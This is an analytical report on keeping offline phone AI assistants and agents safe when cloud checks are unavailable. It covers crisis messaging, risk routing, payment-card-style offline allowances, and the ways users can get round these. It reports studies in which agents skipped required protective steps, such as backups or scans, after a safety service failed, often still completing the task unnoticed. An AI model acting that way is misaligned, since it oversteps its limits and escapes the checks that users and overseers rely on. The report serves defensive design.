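A warning can make people trust an AI system less without helping them decide when to rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a set of cards about specific risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and cards about health risks lowered it further. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Among participants who disliked analytical thinking, those who read the cards were less confident than those who saw only the disclaimer.

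Participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance. Few people give small print on a phone that much attention, so an ordinary label would probably do less. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people and found that a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much they said it influenced them. This evidence is weak, partly because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one.

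A label is more useful if it includes an instruction. "This phone is offline and nobody has checked this answer, so read the packet before you take another tablet" gives a worried person a way to catch an error, while "This answer may be wrong" doesn't help them decide what to do.

The warning label protects honest users because they want to avoid mistakes and can act on it. Someone who wants to hurt another person has already read the instructions by the time they see the label, and they can check the details later, when they are online. The label might make them doubt a complicated procedure, but it doesn't remove any harmful content from the reply.

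### Four requests

If a parent types, "My toddler has swallowed drain cleaner," the best response is prewritten first aid, shown immediately. The instructions should include phoning the emergency services or a poison centre (after switching off airplane mode if it is on), not making the child vomit, keeping the container for the medical team, and starting CPR if the child stops breathing. An attacker would learn only what a first-aid leaflet contains, provided the text leaves out which products or amounts are most dangerous. The assistant can therefore show it even when the trigger has classified the message with low confidence.

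A person who writes that they want to die also needs a stored message, but it shouldn't disrupt the conversation. People interviewed by Siddals and colleagues often complained that scripted warnings did this. The message could ask whether the person is in danger right now, give the number of a local crisis line, and suggest going to someone nearby and moving away from anything they might use to hurt themselves. The on-device model could then keep talking with them about how to get through the next few hours, and the stored message would reappear if they asked about suicide methods.

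The message doesn't help an attacker. The greater danger is that the person gets information about methods by rephrasing the request. When Uppaal and colleagues gave the models each ambiguous request in five wordings, 25% of the sets drew both safe and unsafe replies. The assistant should therefore take a warning sign into account for the rest of the conversation, and not treat a later question about tablets as an ordinary medicine query.

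The best source for a question about a medicine dose is a leaflet stored on the phone. The assistant can show the printed dose, the daily maximum and the warnings, including the alcohol warning that answers the earlier question about sleeping pills. If a child's dose depends on weight, a simple calculator with checked rules should work it out, because small models have given doses wrong by a factor of ten. If the leaflet isn't on the phone, the assistant should say so and not guess.

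An attacker, or someone planning an overdose, could learn the safe daily maximum from the offline assistant, which is also on the packet, but not the lethal dose. A nurse who asks for the lethal dose gets the same answer. Connected models adjust more to who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health cases and found that on medication questions they recommended consulting a professional in 58% of replies when the asker wrote as a clinician, but in over 95% when the asker wrote as a patient or caregiver. Treating clinicians differently makes sense if they are who they say they are. An offline phone can't check this, so a general assistant should ignore the claim, but a product for hospitals could verify its users before they lose the connection.

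A request for weapon instructions has almost no safe partial answer. A bare refusal is best, because no honest user urgently needs the instructions and even a general overview may help the wrong person. The assistant can still help with a related safe task. For example, someone who has found an old grenade in a shed needs to know to leave it alone, keep others away and call the police. An attacker gets nothing useful from either reply, but may get more by asking questions that the trigger doesn't recognise as dangerous. Better reduced answers wouldn't prevent this, because those questions never receive one. Such missed questions may matter most for dangerous substances. In *OpenSafeIntent*, the models had the most trouble staying safe across all three versions of a task when it involved dangerous substances or private data.

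### Routing by how bad a failure would be

The four requests need different treatment mainly because their worst outcomes differ. *RADE*, the November 2026 proposal for risk-based routing, proposes making such choices explicit by separating failures that can reasonably be priced, such as a mistaken refund, from severe ones that can't, such as a serious medical error. The developer subtracts the expected cost of the priced failures, along with computing and staff costs, from the value of the correct answers. Each severe failure instead has a maximum probability, and a system that exceeds it is unacceptable however useful it is otherwise.

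Suppose a developer allows at most one severe dosing error per 10,000 medicine questions. The on-device model makes one per 200, and a leaflet search makes one per 20,000. (These figures are invented.) The developer rules out the model's answers, even if users prefer them. The leaflet search is within the limit, so the developer can compare it with refusing to answer and see which is better.

These limits can also fail to protect offline users if they apply only to the average across all users. If 2% of medicine questions come from offline users and the cloud makes no severe errors, the on-device model's rate of one in 200 becomes one in 10,000 overall. The product appears to meet its limit, while offline users face 50 times the permitted risk. *RADE* says the limits should hold for each affected group as well as overall, which would prevent this if the developer treated offline users as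 a group. Developers still need the separate test of the local path described earlier to account for attackers, because the framework calculates probabilities from the requests a product normally receives.

The proposal gives an offline clinical assistant as one example and recommends that it have a narrow scope, show the date of its evidence, abstain often and refer users to a clinician. Abstaining can mean asking for missing information, looking up another source or using a calculator, as well as refusing. All of these can work on a phone without a connection, but reaching a stronger model or a remote human reviewer requires one.

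*RADE* describes its framework as conceptual and reports no experiment, and nobody has tested the framework. Under the framework, a request that ends without a correct completion earns no value, so a developer would have to decide whether a reduced answer, such as correct but partial first-aid advice, counts as a correct completion. If it doesn't, the calculation treats that advice as no more useful than a refusal.

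### What California requires for self-harm

The law already settles part of the offline policy for some products. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. Such a chatbot may engage with users only if its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include showing users who express suicidal thoughts a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol online. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025), its sponsor.

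The text doesn't mention connections or make an exception for offline use, and its definitions depend on what the chatbot does and who makes it available, not on where the model runs. If the crisis notice came from a server and the chatbot kept working offline without it, the operator would apparently break the law as soon as a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Someone injured as a result could sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Storing the notice on the phone is an easy way to meet that part of the duty.

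Reporting is harder to do offline. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued, without including any personal information about users. A phone that shows the notice offline would have to count it and send the count later. The law doesn't specify what an operator should do about phones that never reconnect.

Many phone assistants may fall outside the law. It excludes, for instance, bots used only for customer service or technical assistance, and stand-alone voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user. But a general assistant that people confide in might be covered. A bill to amend the section that contains the crisis duty passed the Senate 38–0 and was before an Assembly committee in July 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB300*, 2026).

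### How payment cards limit offline spending

A shop's card terminal normally asks the customer's bank to approve a payment. When it can't, some cards can approve the payment themselves, within limits. EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022), part of the technical standard for chip cards, sets out three checks that a terminal can make:

- A floor limit sets the amount at which a payment should go online. The terminal can add up recent payments from the same card, so that a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a purchase.
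- Random selection sends some smaller payments online too, and payments close to the floor limit have a higher chance of selection.
- A counter tracks how many transactions the card has made since its last successful online check.

The counter has two limits. Suppose they are 5 and 10, and the card last completed an online check at its 50th transaction. At the 56th, the card has passed the lower limit, so the terminal should go online but may still approve the payment if it can't. At the 61st, the card has passed the upper limit, and the bank may want the terminal to reject any payment it can't check. The count restarts only after an online transaction in which the card confirms it is dealing with the real bank. If the terminal can't read the counter, or the numbers don't make sense, it treats both limits as exceeded.

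Countries set these limits according to what people need during an outage. In Sweden, banks and shops have offered wider offline payments since July 2026 for food, medicines and fuel, during disruptions of up to seven days. *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a memo from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, sets a floor limit of at least 2,000 kronor per purchase. The card's total allowance should cover at least a week of a household's essential shopping, and it resets when the card goes online. Customers must insert the card and enter a PIN, and terminals must try to connect first. Most people under 18 can't pay offline because their cards work only online.

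Some schemes require a successful check before the connection fails. According to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026), holders of existing cards can spend up to 50,000 krónur offline only after making a PIN-verified payment. Adyen, a payments company, lets shops take card payments on an ordinary phone. The phone must pass a security check by Adyen's servers before it goes offline, and it can then accept payments for 24 consecutive hours. By contrast, Visa describes a set-up for online-only terminals in the United States with a floor limit of zero, which sends every payment online.

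Contactless cards have a related limit, but reaching it triggers a PIN check rather than an online check. The rules in *Exemptions from strong customer authentication* allow payments of up to €50 each without a PIN until the customer has spent €150 or made five payments in a row. The European Banking Authority has ruled that only one of these two limits applies, so a card that counts payments can exceed €150 and one that counts money can exceed five payments. An assistant that counted only flagged requests would similarly give a question about cough syrup the same weight as one about nerve gas.

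It isn't clear how much fraud these limits prevent. *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025), from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, cites an estimate that fraud costs about 1.3p per £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p for unauthorised fraud in general. But the estimate doesn't separate offline payments from online ones, and it can't show how much of the difference comes from spending limits.

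Research on payment terminals shows what can go wrong offline. In *More is Less*, Pavlides, Clee and colleagues (2025) found that an offline terminal could accept a £25,000 payment from a cloned card. Some fraud checks happen on the bank's side, so they are missing offline. In one attack, the payment system rejected the transaction only when the terminal reconnected, and by then a thief could have left with the goods. Square, which makes the terminal, has since adopted the researchers' fixes.

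### An offline allowance for an assistant

A developer could adapt the card system as follows:

1. While the device is online, the server gives it a signed permission with an expiry date and sets its counter of flagged requests to zero.
2. When the device is offline, each flagged request adds to the counter, with dangerous categories adding more. The device keeps a record of the requests.
3. At a lower limit, the assistant asks the user to connect but continues as before. At an upper limit, or when the permission expires, it gives only stored text in reply to flagged requests.
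4. When the device reconnects, it sends the record to the server. The server reviews it and decides whether to renew the permission and reset the counter.

The counter limits repeated misuse but not a single serious request. If the upper limit is ten and the on-device model answers flagged requests until then, an attacker would get seven or eight harmful replies at the 76% rate from the worked example. That might seriously hinder someone who needs hundreds of different scam messages, but one good answer could be enough for a poisoner. Requests for weapons should therefore have no allowance.

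False alarms would also use up honest users' allowance. If the trigger wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, a person who sends 50 requests a day loses one unit a day and reaches the limit of ten after ten days offline. A nurse who asks mostly about medicines would reach it much sooner.

Even if permission to work offline expires after 24 hours, someone can switch off the network for five minutes, ask a question and reconnect. The time limit mainly affects people who stay offline for a long time to keep using an old vulnerability, since the phone has to connect to renew the permission and can then download the fix.

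Delayed review can prevent only later harm. Unlike a bank, which can take back a payment or absorb the loss, a provider can't take back a reply. It can still close the account, refuse to renew the permission or warn a potential victim. Review may also help someone who wrote about suicide the night before, if the assistant asks how they are when the phone reconnects.

The table shows how each measure copes with three ways around it, assuming that the user hasn't altered the software.

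| Measure | User resets the clock | User reinstalls the app | User never reconnects | Privacy cost | Cost to people offline for weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter of flagged requests | No effect | Returns to zero if the app stores the count | Still works, because the limit stays in force | Low, if only the count leaves the phone | False alarms gradually use up the allowance |
| Permission that expires | Lasts longer if the app trusts the phone's date | Fails if a new copy starts with a fresh permission | Still works, because the permission runs out | Low, though the server learns when the device connects | Full answers stop on a fixed date, however little they use the assistant |
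| Review on reconnection | Times may be wrong, but the requests remain | Deletes the record if the app stores it | Fails completely | High, because the provider sees private questions | None until they reconnect, when the provider receives weeks of questions at once |

Two defences against reinstalling could be adapted from card rules. A new copy of the app could start with no allowance until it has contacted the server, much as existing Icelandic cards need a verified payment first. The assistant could also treat a missing or inconsistent counter as full. Storing the counter and the record in the operating system would protect them better, since deleting the app wouldn't remove them. To limit clock changes, the device can store the latest time it received from a server and reject anything earlier. A user then couldn't set the clock to before the last connection, but could still reset it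 to that moment repeatedly unless the phone also has a timer they can't change.

These defences are weaker on a phone than on a payment card. A bank issues the card, whose chip is hard to alter, and the shop's terminal runs its own checks because the shop wants to be paid. When someone uses an assistant alone, there is no second party to run checks, and the person with a reason to cheat owns the device.

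Review intrudes on privacy the most, especially for people who went offline to keep a question to themselves. The device could send only totals, such as four flagged questions about medicines, though even a total can reveal an illness. It would be fairer to let users choose whether to allow later review before they ask anything. Those who agreed could have a larger allowance for moderately risky questions, and those who declined would get stored text and leaflets, with no record leaving the phone. An attacker could agree and then never reconnect, so the larger allowance should cover only requests that the developer would be willing to answer without review.

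People who are offline for weeks need a way to keep their access. With a seven-day permission, an aid worker on a three-week posting would lose full answers to flagged questions for the last two weeks. Renewal needs only a short signed message, so a brief stop somewhere with a weak signal would be enough if the records could be uploaded later. A clinic could arrange a longer permission in advance for named staff. If a general product offered longer permissions to anyone who said they were travelling, attackers could get them by making the same claim.

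No limit should apply to the stored first aid and crisis messages. Sweden widened offline payments for food, medicines and fuel because people can't wait for those until the network returns. A parent whose child has swallowed drain cleaner on the tenth day without a signal can't wait for first aid instructions either.

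## Assistants that act as well as answer

A user can read a reduced answer and think about it before doing anything. The user loses that chance when the assistant itself can send messages, change files, control a device or queue a payment. Such an assistant, known as an agent, usually picks a tool, reads the result and then picks the next tool. The evidence comes from experiments with agents whose tools failed, prototypes that spread agents over several devices, and driverless taxis in San Francisco, which are a different technology. None of it covers a phone assistant that loses its cloud check partway through a task.

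### What disconnection stops and what it delays

Airplane mode prevents much of the harm an agent could do, because an email or a bank transfer can't leave the phone without a network. The agent can still delete files on the phone and control anything it reaches over Bluetooth, such as a door lock. It can also queue actions to run once the connection returns.

Blocking only the address of the safety check is more dangerous than disconnecting entirely, because the rest of the internet still works. An agent that fails open, meaning it proceeds when it can't reach the check, can send the message or upload the file immediately.

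Queued actions are a risk because software normally tries to complete them. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents across servers and devices. In one of its tests, an emulated Android phone lost its link to the cloud for about ten seconds at a time, and all 20 tasks submitted during these outages ran once the link came back. The task was harmless (opening the settings screen), and the phone's permissions did not change during the test. If the queued task were a payment, running it after reconnection could be costly.

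Suppose someone on a flight asks the assistant to pay a builder's invoice. The on-device model misreads 1,200 as 12,000 and queues the payment. When the phone reconnects after landing, the money may be sent before any cloud model has checked the request. The builder may also have sent a corrected invoice during the flight. The device should therefore queue the payment as a request that still needs approval. After reconnecting, it should send the request through the cloud check, confirm that the user still wants it, and only then pay.

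That order is easy to get wrong when another app does the sending. The assistant has to run the cloud check before it puts an email in the mail app's outbox, because the mail app will send the email as soon as it can, whatever the result of a later check.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home prototype with a protection against out-of-date commands. A coordinating agent issues a short-lived permission, called a lease, for each change to a device. The lease specifies who may act, on which device, within what limits and until when. It also identifies the version of the home's records that the decision relied on. In one test, an agent went offline, came back and repeated an old command. The system rejected the command in all five trials because the records had changed in the meantime.

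Checking a lease took less than 0.01 milliseconds in at least 95% of cases and used only information already in the home. But the prototype's language models ran in the cloud. Zhan and colleagues also assumed that agents might crash but would not attack the system.

### What agents do when a protective step fails

An agent that can't complete one step often looks for another way to finish the task, which may skip a safety check. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 12 tasks to seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four tasks involved changing or deleting files, four uploading them, and four querying a database. Each task required a protective step, such as keeping a copy of a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it.

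The study assumes an attacker who can make the protective service fail for a while but can't alter the agent's instructions or tools. A user can do the same by blocking a cloud safety check.

The researchers ran the tasks 756 times, with no faults, with random faults, or with faults aimed at the protective step. In 41 of the 249 runs with targeted faults that ended normally (16.5%), the agent dropped the protection after the fault and went ahead. With random faults, it did so in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%). Part of the gap is because agents didn't encounter faults equally often in the two conditions. In 39 of the 50 runs where the agent dropped the protection, it still completed the task, so a developer who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

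Agents skipped the required protection even in 84 of 251 runs with no faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it acted without one from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted runs. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a developer has to test an agent both with the check working and with it down.

Telling the agent about the failure didn't reliably help. In a second experiment with four of the models, it made little difference whether the protective service reported its status as failed, incomplete or unknown. In 68 runs the agent carried on after receiving genuine evidence that the protection was not in place. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase. A disconnected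 cloud check fails every time, so an instruction such as "do not act if the check is unavailable" is weak protection if only the model enforces it.

All of this took place in a test environment. The models were too large to run on a phone, and some date from 2024. The protective service failed while the agent's other tools kept working, which resembles a blocked server address more than airplane mode.

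### Attaching the condition to the effect

Ma and colleagues propose a defence called ARGUS, in which software outside the model enforces the safety conditions. The developer attaches each condition to an effect, such as a file leaving the device, and not to a particular sequence of tools. The agent may find a new route, but the same condition applies at the end of it. ARGUS has three parts:

1. A manager lists the conditions for each proposed action and the evidence that the agent has met them. For an upload, the evidence covers one exact version of the file, one destination and one user. If anything in the file changes, the earlier scan no longer counts.
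2. A validator can rehearse a new plan on copies of the files and records. Copying a file and then changing it passes. Changing it first and copying it afterwards fails, even though both plans produce a "backup".
3. A controller checks the conditions again immediately before each action, because the file or the user's permission may have changed since the rehearsal.

The researchers tested ARGUS in 864 runs with four models. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without enforcement, and none in the 576 runs scheduled with it. A correctly built gate should produce that result for actions that have to pass through it, but ARGUS can't control a tool that bypasses the gate.

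Blocking unsafe actions left many tasks unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also explained which legitimate alternatives would satisfy the condition. With the same guidance, DeepSeek Flash's safe completions rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The guidance helps only if an alternative exists. A phone can make a backup with a different copying tool, but if the only scanner is on a server, an offline agent has to stop.

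Further scripted tests, in which no language model made the choices, covered permissions that changed between planning and action. Some involved payments recorded in a local database. In 112 cases the permission had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. A version of ARGUS that treated permission as fixed for the session rejected none of these actions, while a version that rechecked it rejected all of them. In 16 of the 112 cases the authorisation service was unavailable, so the second version fails closed when it cannot reach that service.

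Most of ARGUS could run without a network, because a device can store the conditions, compare a file with the evidence, rehearse a plan on copies and block an action by itself. But while offline, it can't discover that an employer withdrew someone's access an hour ago. When an action depends on that kind of permission, the device has to either refuse or rely on a short-lived permission, such as a HearthNet lease, that may be out of date. ARGUS also assumes that the attacker can't alter the conditions or the evidence, but an owner who has modified the device's software could do so.

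### Choosing a route at each step

The risk can change during a task. A request to move a meeting begins with a harmless calendar search and may end with a notice to ten people. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, proposes StepGate, a system that decides at each step whether the device can act alone or needs a cloud model. The on-device model suggests an action, and a small classifier estimates the probability that the action is wrong. If the probability is low, the device acts. If it is moderate, the device can compare several suggestions or revise its first one once. If it is high, StepGate sends the step to a stronger model in the cloud. For actions that change something, StepGate requires a lower estimated probability of error before the device may act alone.

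When neither the local nor the cloud suggestion meets the developer's safety conditions, the agent abstains or asks the user to clarify.

Younesi tested StepGate on 100 scripted tasks in a simulated calendar, inbox, file store and search tool. The tasks took about four steps on average. The on-device model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the model standing in for the cloud had 7 billion.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Steps sent to the larger model |
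|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% | 0% |
| Steps escalated at random | 60% | 30% |
| StepGate | 69% | 30% |
| Larger model only | 82% | 100% |

StepGate's lead over random escalation may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 19 points. In a separate test of 52 single steps, the small model alone took eight wrong actions that outsiders could see or that affected money or privacy, compared with two when StepGate was used.

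Younesi didn't simulate a lost connection or report how well the abstention rule worked, but the results give a rough idea of the cost of each offline policy. An agent that fails open is the small model working alone. It would complete 48% of the tasks and make about four times as many of the riskier errors. An agent that stopped at every step StepGate wanted to escalate would complete far fewer tasks. According to the paper's results table, 55 of the 69 successful tasks used both models, so at most 14 of the 100 could have succeeded without the larger one. (Another sentence in the paper describes the 55% as a share of the successes only, which would raise the limit to about 31.)

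Failing closed can do more harm with an agent than with a chatbot, because one blocked step can spoil a whole task. It can also leave the user worse off than before, for instance if the agent has cancelled a meeting but can't book its replacement. Before starting, an offline agent should work out which later steps may need the cloud and postpone the whole task if it can't finish safely.

### When driverless taxis waited for confirmation

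A machine that stops in traffic is still taking an action that has consequences. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes this to a backlog of requests. The company had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of confirmation requests, and some cars waited in the street for a reply. By this account the cars were still connected, and the remote workers' slow replies left waiting cars stuck just as a lost connection would have.

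Evidence from a city hearing in March 2026 fits that explanation. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among the just over 800 cars that entered the affected area, and about 70 remote assistants. Even if all 70 had been on duty, each would have had more than 11 cars to handle. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) adds that the count covered stops of at least two minutes. So many long stops are hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement that its cars "occasionally" ask for confirmation, though the published figures don't show how many of those cars were waiting for a reply and how many were stuck in traffic.

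The delays endangered people outside the cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to tell the cars about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights during such an outage. Removing the need for confirmation is reasonable if the cars handle these junctions well by themselves. The 7,000 crossings suggest they do, but Waymo didn't say how often remote workers had corrected a car's choice.

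The remedy still depends partly on a connection, because the car has to receive news of the outage. If a disaster also took down the mobile network, the car would have to recognise the situation itself. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the engineering professor Missy Cummings calling for backup remote operations during catastrophic failures. Extra staff would shorten a backlog, but they couldn't help a car with no signal.

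Waymo's experience with floods shows that driving on is not a safe default either. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In November its cars blocked streets in San Francisco again, apparently because they wouldn't drive through water. The developer has to decide in advance what counts as a safe stopping point in each situation. A car may need to pull over to the kerb before asking for help, and a phone agent may need to undo a half-finished change before waiting for the cloud.

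### Sorting actions by whether the device can undo them

An offline agent can take more risks with actions it can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from those that only read information to those that nobody can take back. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- The device or service has recorded the earlier state in full.
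- Whoever is acting can put it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Actions that the system doesn't recognise go into the most restrictive class.

A saved copy cannot undo every action. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy, they recovered the original but erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime. Nor can a copy undo a message that someone has already read. *Parallax* (2026) recommends taking a snapshot before any destructive local change and requiring human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a lasting memory, found that very few systems can reverse outside effects such as payments.

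The actions are also hard to classify. A reviewer who worked with AI suggestions agreed with Waghmare and Sufi's draft label for only 75 of 148 tools and placed 67 of the others in a more restrictive class. When a developer is unsure, the stricter class is the safer choice.

For an offline assistant, these findings suggest the following rule.

| Type of action | While offline | After reconnecting |
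|---|---|---|
| Reads information or writes a private draft | Go ahead | No further step |
| Makes a change the device can restore exactly | Save the earlier state, then go ahead | Run the missed check, and undo the change if necessary |
| Affects someone else, can't be restored exactly, or is of an unknown type | Hold it as a request | Check the content and permission again, ask the user, then act |
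| Any action where waiting could cause serious harm | Follow a rule that the developer wrote and tested in advance | Report what happened |

The escalation trigger should still screen the request first, because even an action that is reversible or changes nothing can do harm. The controlling partner in the earlier example only reads information.

Suppose a user on a plane asks the assistant to delete the blurry photos from a holiday. If the phone keeps deleted photos in a recovery folder for a few weeks, the assistant can go ahead, because the user can restore them. If the album is shared, the deletion may also remove the photos from relatives' phones when the user's phone reconnects. The assistant should hide the photos on the user's phone and hold the shared deletion until the user confirms it. It should also hold a request to empty the recovery folder, though the user can still do that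 by hand.

Unlocking a front door over Bluetooth is a harder case. The assistant can lock the door again in a second, but someone may have walked in by then. The action therefore fails the third requirement for exact restoration, and under the rule the assistant should hold the request. Yet holding it could leave the owner outside on a freezing night. The developer needs a separate rule for this case that doesn't depend on the language model's judgement, such as requiring a PIN that the lock itself checks. The owner can then get in without a connection, but a thief who has the unlocked phone and switches off the network still needs the PIN.
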